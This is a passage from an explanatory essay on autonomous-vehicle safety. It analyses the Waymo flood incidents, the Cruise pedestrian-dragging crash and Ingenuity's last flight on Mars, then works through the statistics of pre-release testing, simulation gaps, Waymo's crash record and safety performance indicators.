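The software could already detect flooding, so it was not an unknown unknown. The car's uncertainty was epistemic, because the water had a definite depth but the car lacked that information. The more serious uncertainty was in the specification, which had to define what a car should do about water of unknown depth.

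A better runtime estimate would probably not have saved this car. Suppose stopping in the lane has a loss of 5 and driving into impassable water has a loss of 500. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable is above 1 per cent. It should therefore stop whether the estimate is 30 or 90 per cent, but a rule that only slows the car would just slow it in both cases.

A better estimate would help with the opposite error, stopping for water that is safe to cross. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic at a patch of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. If Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for all water, they would have blocked traffic like this much more often. To tell a deep flood from a shallow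 one, the car needs some measure of depth.

Waymo's interim remedy avoided the problem of water depth. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. In Gansch and Adee's terms, this was prevention through a smaller ODD. Waymo applied it to the whole fleet within a day, but it works only if the company knows in time where the water will be. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the incident, and a permanent remedy was still in development when the company filed the recall form.

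A storm in Atlanta on 20 May left an empty Waymo car stuck on a flooded street and held up several others. Waymo told the local newspaper that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory, though it added that such alerts are only one of its inputs (AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026)). The interim remedy in the filing changed where and when the cars drove, not how they responded to water, so The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* isn't quite right to describe this as the failure of a software patch. Waymo had suspended service in six cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

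An AJC journalist was in a Waymo car during the storm, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over and chose a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. At a bridge it took the lane with more water and got stuck again. This is one passenger's account, but it describes a different failure from the one in San Antonio. A car that enters water without slowing has probably not recognised the water, so a better runtime estimate might well have helped. The choice of car park also shows a weakness of fallbacks, because the car looked for a safe place using the same perception that had trouble with water.

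AJC also asked how the cars would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, but Waymo didn't answer.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence mainly from the published technical review, part of an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

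| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is accelerating through 9 km/h |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
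| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 m |

The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman but did not account for a possible collision between them. Cruise staff defended this by calling the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical." This exact event is rare, but Koopman points out that the woman could just as well have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the robotaxi's lane. Even without foreseeing the Nissan's impact, engineers could have treated a pedestrian stranded between moving cars as a reason for the robotaxi to slow down.

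Instead, the robotaxi accelerated from 9 to about 22 km/h during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was crossing its lane for the first time, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the behaviour inconsistent with Californian traffic law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. A specification that only checks whether two paths will cross omits most of these duties.

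According to the review, the robotaxi could have avoided touching her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Arithmetic supports this, although the margin was small. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² must start braking within about 0.3 seconds to stop within 6.6 m. Few human drivers could react that fast, but the industry often presents fast reactions as a main advantage of machines.

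The collision detection system next got her position wrong and classified the impact as a side impact. It relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the software recognised her only intermittently. She was also so close to the bumper that the robotaxi's own body hid much of her from the lidar. This uncertainty was epistemic, and the robotaxi had the missing evidence, since a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them.

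A better estimate of her position would have helped only if the software could represent a person under the car and had a rule for responding to one. The robotaxi stayed still for about a twentieth of a second before it tried to reach a "minimal risk condition". The industry's definition of this term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and Koopman notes that the risk need not be minimal. A map error also contributed to the decision to move. The robotaxi's response is a clear case of the semantic gap, because people who tell a driver to pull over after a collision assume that the driver will first check whether anyone is under the car. The review concedes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

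A simple rule might have worked better than a more precise estimate. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, argues that the robotaxi could have avoided dragging the pedestrian entirely by waiting for remote confirmation before moving after the crash. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. Waiting was the problem in the San Francisco power cut, but after the collision it would have taken only a few seconds. Although a car stopped in a dark lane may be hit from behind, that risk seems small compared with driving over someone.

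A much cruder check finally ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back, one wheel began to spin, and the software slowed the car to a stop when it detected the slip. Without this check, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m. The check worked without any model of what was wrong, which is a good argument for having a few monitors that check only for movement that doesn't match the commands.

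The review found no hardware or software failure, so under ISO 21448 the causes were functional insufficiencies. The company did not survive the aftermath. Its crash report left out the dragging, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. Its chief executive resigned, and Koopman adds that the company dismissed many other leaders and cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

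### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity was a small helicopter that NASA sent to Mars to show that flight there was possible. NASA planned up to five flights in 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years. On 18 January 2024 it climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. By 32 seconds, it was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. Pictures later showed severe damage to its rotor blades.

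The helicopter measured its movement with a downward-looking camera that tracked visible features on the ground. In simplified form, the calculation is

v = h × ω

where v is the speed over the ground, h the height and ω the angle by which the features shift each second. At a height of 12 m, a shift of 0.1 radians a second means a speed of 1.2 m/s. On flat ground the software can use one height for everything in the picture. If a slope brings the ground to within 10 m, the same shift means only 1 m/s, and the software overestimates the speed. If the ground has no visible features, there is no shift to measure.

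NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that engineers had designed this system for pebbly, flat terrain, but the helicopter's last flight was over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. About 20 seconds after take-off, one second into the descent, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. In the most likely scenario, errors in its speed estimate led to a fast sideways landing on a slope, the helicopter tipped, and the sudden movement overloaded the blades. Small sensor errors are enough to cause this. Without a visual reference, an accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² makes a craft's speed estimate wrong by 1.2 m/s after 12 seconds.

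NASA calls this the most likely of several possible scenarios, since investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told a scientific meeting that steep local slopes might have combined with the bland terrain, according to SpaceNews.

The uncertainty was epistemic, and the engineers had known from the beginning that they were assuming pebbly, flat ground. This was a reasonable simplification for five flights. It stopped being true when the helicopter flew over different terrain, which had the same effect as drift, although nothing on Mars had changed. There had also been a warning, since similar ripples gave the navigation system trouble on 22 December, during Flight 70, according to a picture caption in NASA JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024).

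A better estimate of uncertainty during flight would have come too late to help much. The number of features being tracked is already a decent measure of uncertainty, but a helicopter that loses them while descending still has to land. Before take-off, the same measure could have helped the team choose a site with more texture, if one was within reach. Continuing to fly was probably the right decision anyway. NASA could justify risking an uncrewed demonstrator that had already made 14 times as many flights as planned, but a robotaxi company can't justify a known weakness that way.

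In all three accidents the machine had some evidence of trouble, whether a flood detection, a camera view of someone's legs or a shortage of features to track. But it had no suitable response, or no time left to carry one out. Three accidents with unusually good public records can't show how common this pattern is, and the evidence is always easier to spot afterwards. Still, they suggest that engineers should put as much effort into how a machine responds to uncertainty as into measuring that uncertainty more precisely.

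### From simulation to the road

The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues describes two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. If it is easier than reality, it produces false confidence, because a system passes its tests and then fails in use. A simulator can also produce false alarms by including difficulties that don't exist in reality, so engineers spend their time on faults that would never occur.

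Both happened in the 2025 experiment, in which Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems on the small laboratory car. One was an end-to-end network, trained on real recordings, that steered from camera images. The other was modular, with lidar to find obstacles and separate software to plan a path around them. Each drove real indoor tracks and simulated copies of them. In a third arrangement, the real car moved around the track but its software received simulated sensor data. In the fourth, mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

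| Track and driving system | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
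| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the easy track, simulation gave the right answer every time. On the hard track, it overstated the end-to-end system's risk of failure and understated the modular system's. Engineers relying on the simulated results would have chosen the modular system, which failed half its real runs, over the end-to-end system, which failed none. Ranking the systems wrongly is worse than getting a failure rate wrong, because people often defend simulation by saying that it can at least rank designs.

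The modular system's failures came from perception. When the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs on the hard track, both in reality and in simulation. The simulated lidar had been too clean to reveal the problem. In the new room, the end-to-end network faced an unfamiliar background, which the simulator did not reproduce well enough to show its effect. Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests in every row. But they need a real car in a real place, so engineers can't use them to test millions of situations overnight.

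The samples are small. If the hard track had been equally difficult for the modular system in reality and in simulation, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of all four failures occurring in reality. The end-to-end system's five-to-nothing result is much harder to attribute to chance. But repeated runs on one track with a toy-sized car at walking pace are weak evidence about other tracks or robotaxis in traffic.

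*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems in the simulator CARLA, pairs each route that contains something unfamiliar with an ordinary route at the same place and with the same traffic. Comparing a system's results on the two routes isolates the effect of the unfamiliar element. The paper does not claim that these results transfer directly to real deployment, and the laboratory experiment supports this caution. Both routes in a pair share whatever the simulator gets wrong about the sensors, so comparing them does not reveal those errors.

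About three-quarters of the 235 studies in the survey try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, for instance by making simulated images more realistic. Only 61 of them report more than one family of measurements, such as what the sensors register and how the car then behaves. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that even this doesn't establish whether a particular discrepancy changes the outcome of a test. Making a simulated street look more like a real one doesn't necessarily make the test results more reliable. None of the studies focuses mainly on localisation, a vehicle's estimate of its own position and motion, although seven include it among their targets. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so companies may know more about their own simulators than they have published.

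## How much can testing before release establish?

A simulator can rank two designs in the wrong order, so companies also drive real cars on real roads before release and count what goes wrong. The distance they must drive depends on the collision rate they want to claim.

### The distance behind a claim

Suppose collisions happen at random at an average rate of λ per kilometre. Under the Poisson model, the usual one for counts of rare events, the chance of driving d kilometres without a collision is e^(−λd). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate is below λ, engineers must drive so far that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

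e^(−λd) = 0.05, so d = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The mean distance between collisions is 1/λ, so the test has to cover about three times that distance. For a mean distance of 3.85 million km, an example from Burton and colleagues (2026), the formula gives 11.5 million km, though they print 11.6. A collision during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but the test then has to cover more distance.

| Collisions in the test | Multiple of the mean distance | Kilometres needed (millions) |
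|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 40.5 |

The company has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it plans for 11.5 million km without a collision, then extends the test to 18.3 million km after one occurs, a car whose collision rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

A car that is safer than claimed can also fail the test. A car twice as safe as claimed has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 11.5 million km without a collision, and even one ten times as safe as claimed fails about a quarter of the time.

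The distances are much longer for deaths. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the formula gives 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. RAND's best-known figure, 8.8 billion miles, is for the stricter goal of estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, which takes about 96 deaths. A post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the calculation that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 400 years to cover that distance. The post objects that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need only 14 years, which is correct, but a company with that many cars on public roads has already released them.

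The claimed rate needs a justification too. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct an example from an annex to ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any part failing. The example concerns automatic emergency braking, which can brake for something that isn't there and cause a rear-end collision. In the example, false braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, then apply a safety factor to make the target stricter. The benchmark is cautious in that most false braking doesn't end in a collision, but generous in that it assumes the system prevents every rear-end collision, which no such system can do.

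This method works for driver assistance because a human driver catches most failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by BMW engineers and co-authors, describes how the company assured its first system that drives without constant supervision. It gives the example of a lane-keeping aid that may fail once in 1,000 hours. By the same formula, 3,000 hours without a failure would support a claim that the aid meets that limit. Without a driver watching, the tolerable failure rate is far lower, and the test distance required quickly becomes impractical. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that such systems need about as much real-world test driving as driver assistance does. The formula does not support that suggestion, so the rest of the evidence would have to come from sources other than real-world test driving.

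### When the assumptions fail

The Poisson model treats collisions as independent, but a storm or a power cut can affect many cars at once. If collisions came in groups of three, the groups would occur at a third of the collision rate. A fleet exactly at the limit would then have a 37 per cent chance of driving 11.5 million km without a collision, so such a record would be much weaker evidence.

The model also assumes a constant rate, which in practice requires the software to stay unchanged. If a company spreads the distance evenly over ten versions, the last version has driven only 1.15 million km. A version whose rate is exactly at the limit would have a 74 per cent chance of driving that far without a collision.

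Test conditions must resemble conditions in service. Suppose a car's collision rate is 20 times as high in heavy rain as on dry roads, and heavy rain accounts for 2 per cent of the test kilometres but 10 per cent of the kilometres in service. The car will then have about twice as many collisions per kilometre in service as in the test, even though the car is unchanged.

Before release, a safety driver usually also rides in the car and takes over when it seems about to make a mistake. The collision count therefore reflects the car and the driver together. Engineers have to simulate the seconds after each takeover to estimate what the car would have done alone, and any errors in the simulator affect the result.

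### Surprises seen only once

Test drives also turn up surprises, such as a sofa in the road or a cyclist carrying a ladder. Engineers can fix the software's response to each one, but they would also like to know how many kinds of surprise they haven't seen yet.

A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking gives a partial answer. If N is the number of recorded surprises and N₁ the number that belong to a type seen exactly once, then

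P(next surprise is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

If 400 of 1,000 recorded surprises are each the only one of their type, the next surprise has about a 40 per cent chance of being of a new type. This estimate treats the next surprise like a record picked at random from the 1,000 and compared with the other 999. In 400 cases out of 1,000, none of the others is of the same type.

Gansch and Adee gave their imaginary camera a 10 per cent chance of meeting an object outside its list, but had no data to support the figure. The Good–Turing estimate can produce such a figure from a test log. It measures how often new types turn up, but doesn't identify them or show how dangerous they are. It also depends on how engineers sort the log. If they file the sofa and a mattress under "furniture", N₁ falls and so does the estimate, although the road is no more predictable.

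By the same estimate, even if the engineers fix every type on the list perfectly, surprises will still occur at about 40 per cent of the old rate, because that share comes from types they haven't seen. Koopman has argued that a long tail of rare types could therefore keep a company from reaching acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them one at a time.

How serious this is depends on how many types of rare event there are and how often each occurs. Suppose that in each of two cities a car meets a surprise every 10,000 km. The first city has ten types of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 km. The second has 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion km. After 10 million km, engineers in each city have recorded about 1,000 surprises. Those in the first city have seen all ten types about a hundred times each and can fix them all. Those in the second have seen about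 1,000 types, nearly all of them once, and fixing every one reduces the rate of surprises by only 1 per cent.

Real roads lie between these two cities, and the share of types seen only once gives a rough idea of where. Koopman's argument doesn't rule out safety in the second city, because many rare types call for the same response. For example, a car that slows for any solid object it can't identify doesn't need separate fixes for sofas and mattresses. But the engineers would have to show that the general response works on things they have never tested, and a list of fixed failures doesn't show that.

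### Estimating collisions from near misses

So far the test has used only collisions. Near misses are much more common, and researchers can use them to estimate how often something worse will happen by applying extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics developed for events such as floods and storms.

Engineers first need a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision. One candidate is the brake threat number, which compares the braking a car needs to avoid a collision with the hardest braking it can manage. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. They collect all encounters above some threshold u, such as 0.5, and fit a curve to how far these exceed it:

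P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ describes how widely the values spread, and ξ describes how slowly the tail falls toward zero. When ξ is zero, the curve becomes the exponential e^(−(x − u)/σ). Setting x to 1 gives the share of near misses that would end in a collision.

In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson checked this method on a field test of 250,000 km. Its estimates were reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions, and they concluded that it is possible to predict collision frequencies from data without any collisions. This result is attractive because the distance is about a fiftieth of the 11.5 million km above. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) has since applied a similar method, based on the brake threat number, to field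 data from Volvo Cars, and chose the threshold more systematically.

The extrapolation is the weak point. Suppose a test of 250,000 km contains 100 encounters above 0.5, which exceed it by 0.06 on average. With ξ = 0, the curve predicts a collision every 10.4 million km, which comfortably meets a target of 3.85 million km. With ξ = 0.1 and the same average excess, it predicts one every 1.8 million km, which misses the target by a factor of two. But 100 encounters determine ξ only to within about 0.1 either way, so the data aren't enough to distinguish the two cases reliably.

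Estimates also depend on the measure used. In another comparison, Åsljung and colleagues found that measuring the distance to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave more robust estimates than measuring the distance to the collision. They called for more research on such measures.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes collisions are more severe versions of near misses. That is plausible for rear-end collisions, where a driver who brakes a little late on most days occasionally brakes much too late. It is less plausible for a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian in low sun. The car may hit the pedestrian when a threat measure calculated from its own perception has recorded no threat. The method can therefore support a claim about how a car handles hazards it has detected, but it is poor evidence about hazards the car misses.

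Extreme-value statistics may be more useful as an early warning. Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* proposes using them to monitor cars after release. In a hypothetical development case, this greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function, compared with waiting to count actual events.

### Starting from prior confidence

The test for 11.5 million km treats prototypes from careless and careful companies alike. Bayesian inference can take into account what engineers believe about a car before the test. Lorenzo Strigini recalls in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that he and Bev Littlewood framed the problem this way in 1993, with commercial aviation as their example. Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so most of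 the confidence must exist before the test begins.

Engineers could choose beliefs that make the car pass. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars, which reduces this danger by requiring engineers to specify very little. They might state only that they are 90 per cent confident that the car meets an engineering goal of one collision per 38.5 million km, ten times better than the required one per 3.85 million km. The method then uses whichever distribution of beliefs consistent with this statement gives the lowest confidence after the test.

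With no collisions, the worst case is easy to find. It puts the favourable 90 per cent exactly at the goal, and the other 10 per cent just above the limit, where a clean record is least surprising for a car that should fail. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the collision rate at the goal and λ the limit, the confidence after d kilometres without a collision is

θe^(−εd) / (θe^(−εd) + (1 − θ)e^(−λd))

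With these numbers, confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 3.2 million km, little more than a quarter of the 11.5 million. If the prior confidence is only 50 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes 12.6 million km, so a prior this weak does not reduce the testing required.

If the engineers are 90 per cent sure only that the car meets the limit, without any margin, then in the worst case all the good cars are exactly at the limit and all the bad ones are just above it. No amount of driving can tell them apart, so the confidence stays at 90 per cent. To benefit from the method, a company has to aim for a rate well below the limit and have good reasons, normally set out in its safety case, for believing it has succeeded. The method protects against a badly chosen distribution, but it can't correct initial confidence that was too high, such as 90 per cent when it should have been 60.

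### Testing the channels separately

BMW addresses the distance problem by designing the car so that engineers can test its parts. The company's first system of this kind takes over in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to measure its failure rate by driving it. The paper illustrates the alternative with a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect her.

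In the example, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. The engineers add one to each sensor's misses and two to its encounters, so that a sensor with no misses doesn't get a failure rate of zero. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails about 11 times in a million. Testing the whole car as a black box would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same figure, a hundred times as many.

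The saving is real if the failures are independent. Suppose each of the three channels fails once in 1,000 demands, so p = 0.001. The vote fails when at least two channels fail:

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures are shared, so that all three fail together. This adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million, which brings the total to about 13 in a million. The shared failures are more than three times as common as the independent ones. The redundancy is still worth having, because a single sensor fails far more often, but the original estimate was too low by a factor of about four.

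A test with 1,000 encounters would almost certainly miss the problem, because only about one such test in 100 would contain a shared failure. To show by testing alone that shared failures are rarer than 3 in a million, engineers would need about a million encounters without one. That is ten times as many as in the black-box test the design was supposed to avoid. The factor of 100 therefore comes from the engineers' understanding of why the sensors fail, and they need good grounds for that understanding.

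BMW's engineers and their co-authors acknowledge that radar and lidar both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, and that using different types of sensor reduces such common causes of failure but doesn't eliminate them. They also concede that the rarity of failures makes it hard to estimate how strongly they depend on one another. They propose finding the common causes through experiments on a test track and estimating each sensor's performance separately under each condition.

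Splitting the data in this way can change the result a lot. Suppose one encounter in ten involves a stationary object, and each channel misses 0.91 per cent of the time in those encounters and 0.01 per cent of the time in the rest. Each channel still misses one in 1,000 on average, but even if the channels are independent within each condition, the vote fails about 25 times in a million instead of 3, almost always with stationary objects. Engineers can calculate this if they know that stationary objects matter, but if they haven't thought of the common cause, they will still estimate 3 failures in a million.

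The framework also covers much more than voting. In an example with another vehicle partly blocking the lane, the estimated injury rate was about ten times the acceptable rate, and a sensitivity analysis pointed to the car's own speed. The engineers then limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. This is a good argument for testing parts, because a count of collisions would have revealed the problem but not a remedy. The paper's numbers are illustrative, however, so outsiders can't use them to check how safe BMW's car is.

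Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing field testing. For each method, they asked whether engineers could quantify the reduction, what could invalidate it, and which steps of the argument for it were missing. Every method had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing. Continental, a car supplier that would benefit from shorter tests, funded the study, which makes this conclusion more credible. The conclusion doesn't rule out combining methods, since those based on near misses, prior confidence and component tests fail for partly different reasons. But a company that combines them has to show that no single false assumption would undermine all three.

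### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to test some claims directly. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. The table compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the company's published rates and differences.

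| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Crashes expected | Crashes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, restricted to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. The two match less closely than Quartz (2026) suggests when it describes a comparison with human drivers on identical routes. For example, the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

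Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include this adjustment.

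The distance driven is enough for all three outcomes. Even the count of three serious crashes is informative, because a count that low would be plausible only if the long-run average were below about nine, and human drivers would have had 58. Waymo produced the analysis itself, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

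The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent and those with pedestrians by 93 per cent, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Waymo counts rear-end crashes whether its car was in front or behind. A cautious car can't do much about a driver who follows too closely, and sudden stops may cause some of these crashes.

Waymo acknowledges that the distance isn't sufficient for deaths, and doesn't report them separately. At the national rate that RAND used, human driving would produce about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95 per cent confidence, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. These figures are rough, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo points to a simulation of fatal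 crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how well the simulator reproduces perception and the behaviour of other drivers.

The evidence is also thin for some cities. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars have driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes in that distance, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. The record of zero in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes, because human drivers would have had about ten there.

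Most of these miles came after release, and they combine many versions of the software. To show before release that its cars cause serious injuries no more often than human drivers do, Waymo would have needed about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, with the same software and on the same kinds of street. Waymo decides before release whether a new version is safe enough, based on its safety case rather than the crash record, and later uses the record to check whether the decision was right.

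## What does monitoring in the field add to the safety case?

Serious crashes are rare, so it takes a long time to learn from crash records whether releasing a car was the right decision, and the records seldom show which part of the safety case was wrong. To find out sooner, engineers have to monitor whether the safety case's assumptions hold, such as those about how fast the car passes parked vans and how often its camera misses a pedestrian.

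In his *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022), Koopman criticizes car makers for treating a vehicle as safe for life, a belief he calls a "useful fiction". The belief probably did less harm when human drivers handled most surprises. A driverless car can't rely on a human for this, so Koopman wants the fleet to report incidents automatically, early enough for makers to fix most defects before they cause losses.

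In notes from a workshop the same year, Koopman ranked developers' approaches to safety from least to most mature. He put a cycle he calls "drive/crash/fix/drive" near the bottom. Further up, developers follow rules like those of a building code, and higher still they write a full safety case, but they still assume that they know the requirements and the surroundings completely. At the top, they admit that their knowledge is incomplete. They allow for unknown unknowns when they estimate risk, measure signs that precede failures, and treat each incident as a chance to fix a problem before it causes a loss.

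This view could give companies an excuse to release cars too early, since they can leave any defect they missed to the improvement process. Koopman's ranking partly addresses this concern, because a company that learns mainly from crashes is only at the third of his nine steps. But outsiders may find it hard to tell such a company from a mature one, since both put an imperfect car on the road and improve it afterwards. The companies differ in how much they knew before release and whether they measure anything less serious than a crash.

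### Building confidence on public roads

Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar debated a practice they had seen in industry and called bootstrapping. As Troubitsyna and colleagues describe it, a company drives some distance with safety drivers and without a crash, and works out how confident this makes it. It then drives a further distance without safety drivers and uses the longer record to predict how much further it can go.

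The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of the risk in each step. After d kilometres without a collision, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its collision rate is below 3/d. If the rate is exactly at that limit, the expected number of collisions in the next y kilometres is

3y/d

A company that has driven 3 million kilometres without a collision should therefore allow for 0.3 collisions over the next 300,000 kilometres and three over the next 3 million, so expanding in small steps limits the harm. But the formula counts supervised kilometres as if the car had driven them alone, even though safety drivers were there to prevent collisions.

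The participants disagreed about whether a company can responsibly remove the safety driver while it is still testing. Some argued that nobody could sell a driverless car without showing that it works without a driver. Others considered this marketing and wanted a safety driver on board for as long as the company was still building confidence. Taken literally, the stricter view would never allow a first unsupervised kilometre, and supervised driving can't fully show how a car copes when nobody can intervene. But the stricter view rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. Pedestrians never agreed to take part in a test, so the company needs good reasons to expect that first kilometre to be safe.

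The seminar participants also doubted the statistics. Because a single crash spoils a clean record, a company may be tempted to discount it as a freak event, someone else's fault or a problem that the next version has fixed. Any of these explanations may be true, but a company that discounts every crash this way will have a clean record however dangerous its cars are. They suggested starting from the claims of a strong safety case and using field data to raise or lower confidence in them, much like the Bayesian method in the previous section.

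In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose a gradual release in which regulators approve particular uses in particular contexts and revise the list as evidence comes in. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly first approves drugs for limited uses under close oversight. Their example is a delivery drone that must land immediately, wherever it is, if it loses its wireless connection, and could land on a delivery robot. Dense concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone is more dangerous in a city than in a suburb. The regulator could approve suburban deliveries first, or require the drone to land on roofs in the city.

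In the middle stage of their scheme, engineers put the machine into difficult situations under close control to find out where it fails. In the last stage, the machine operates under monitoring, within the approved uses and contexts, and can return to an earlier stage if necessary. This scheme answers the worry about early release better than bootstrapping does, because permission depends on what the engineers have learned about failures as well as on distance driven. It requires a regulator that receives the data and is willing to withdraw permission.

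### Safety performance indicators

Safety performance indicators (SPIs) can provide the data for such decisions. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them. An SPI tests a claim in the safety case by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. But a claim can also be false when the measurement hasn't crossed the threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

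The claim in the first section's safety case was that the car always slows enough beside an obstruction to stop for anyone who emerges. No fleet will do this every time, so suppose the engineers instead claim that the car fails to slow enough at most three times per million km.

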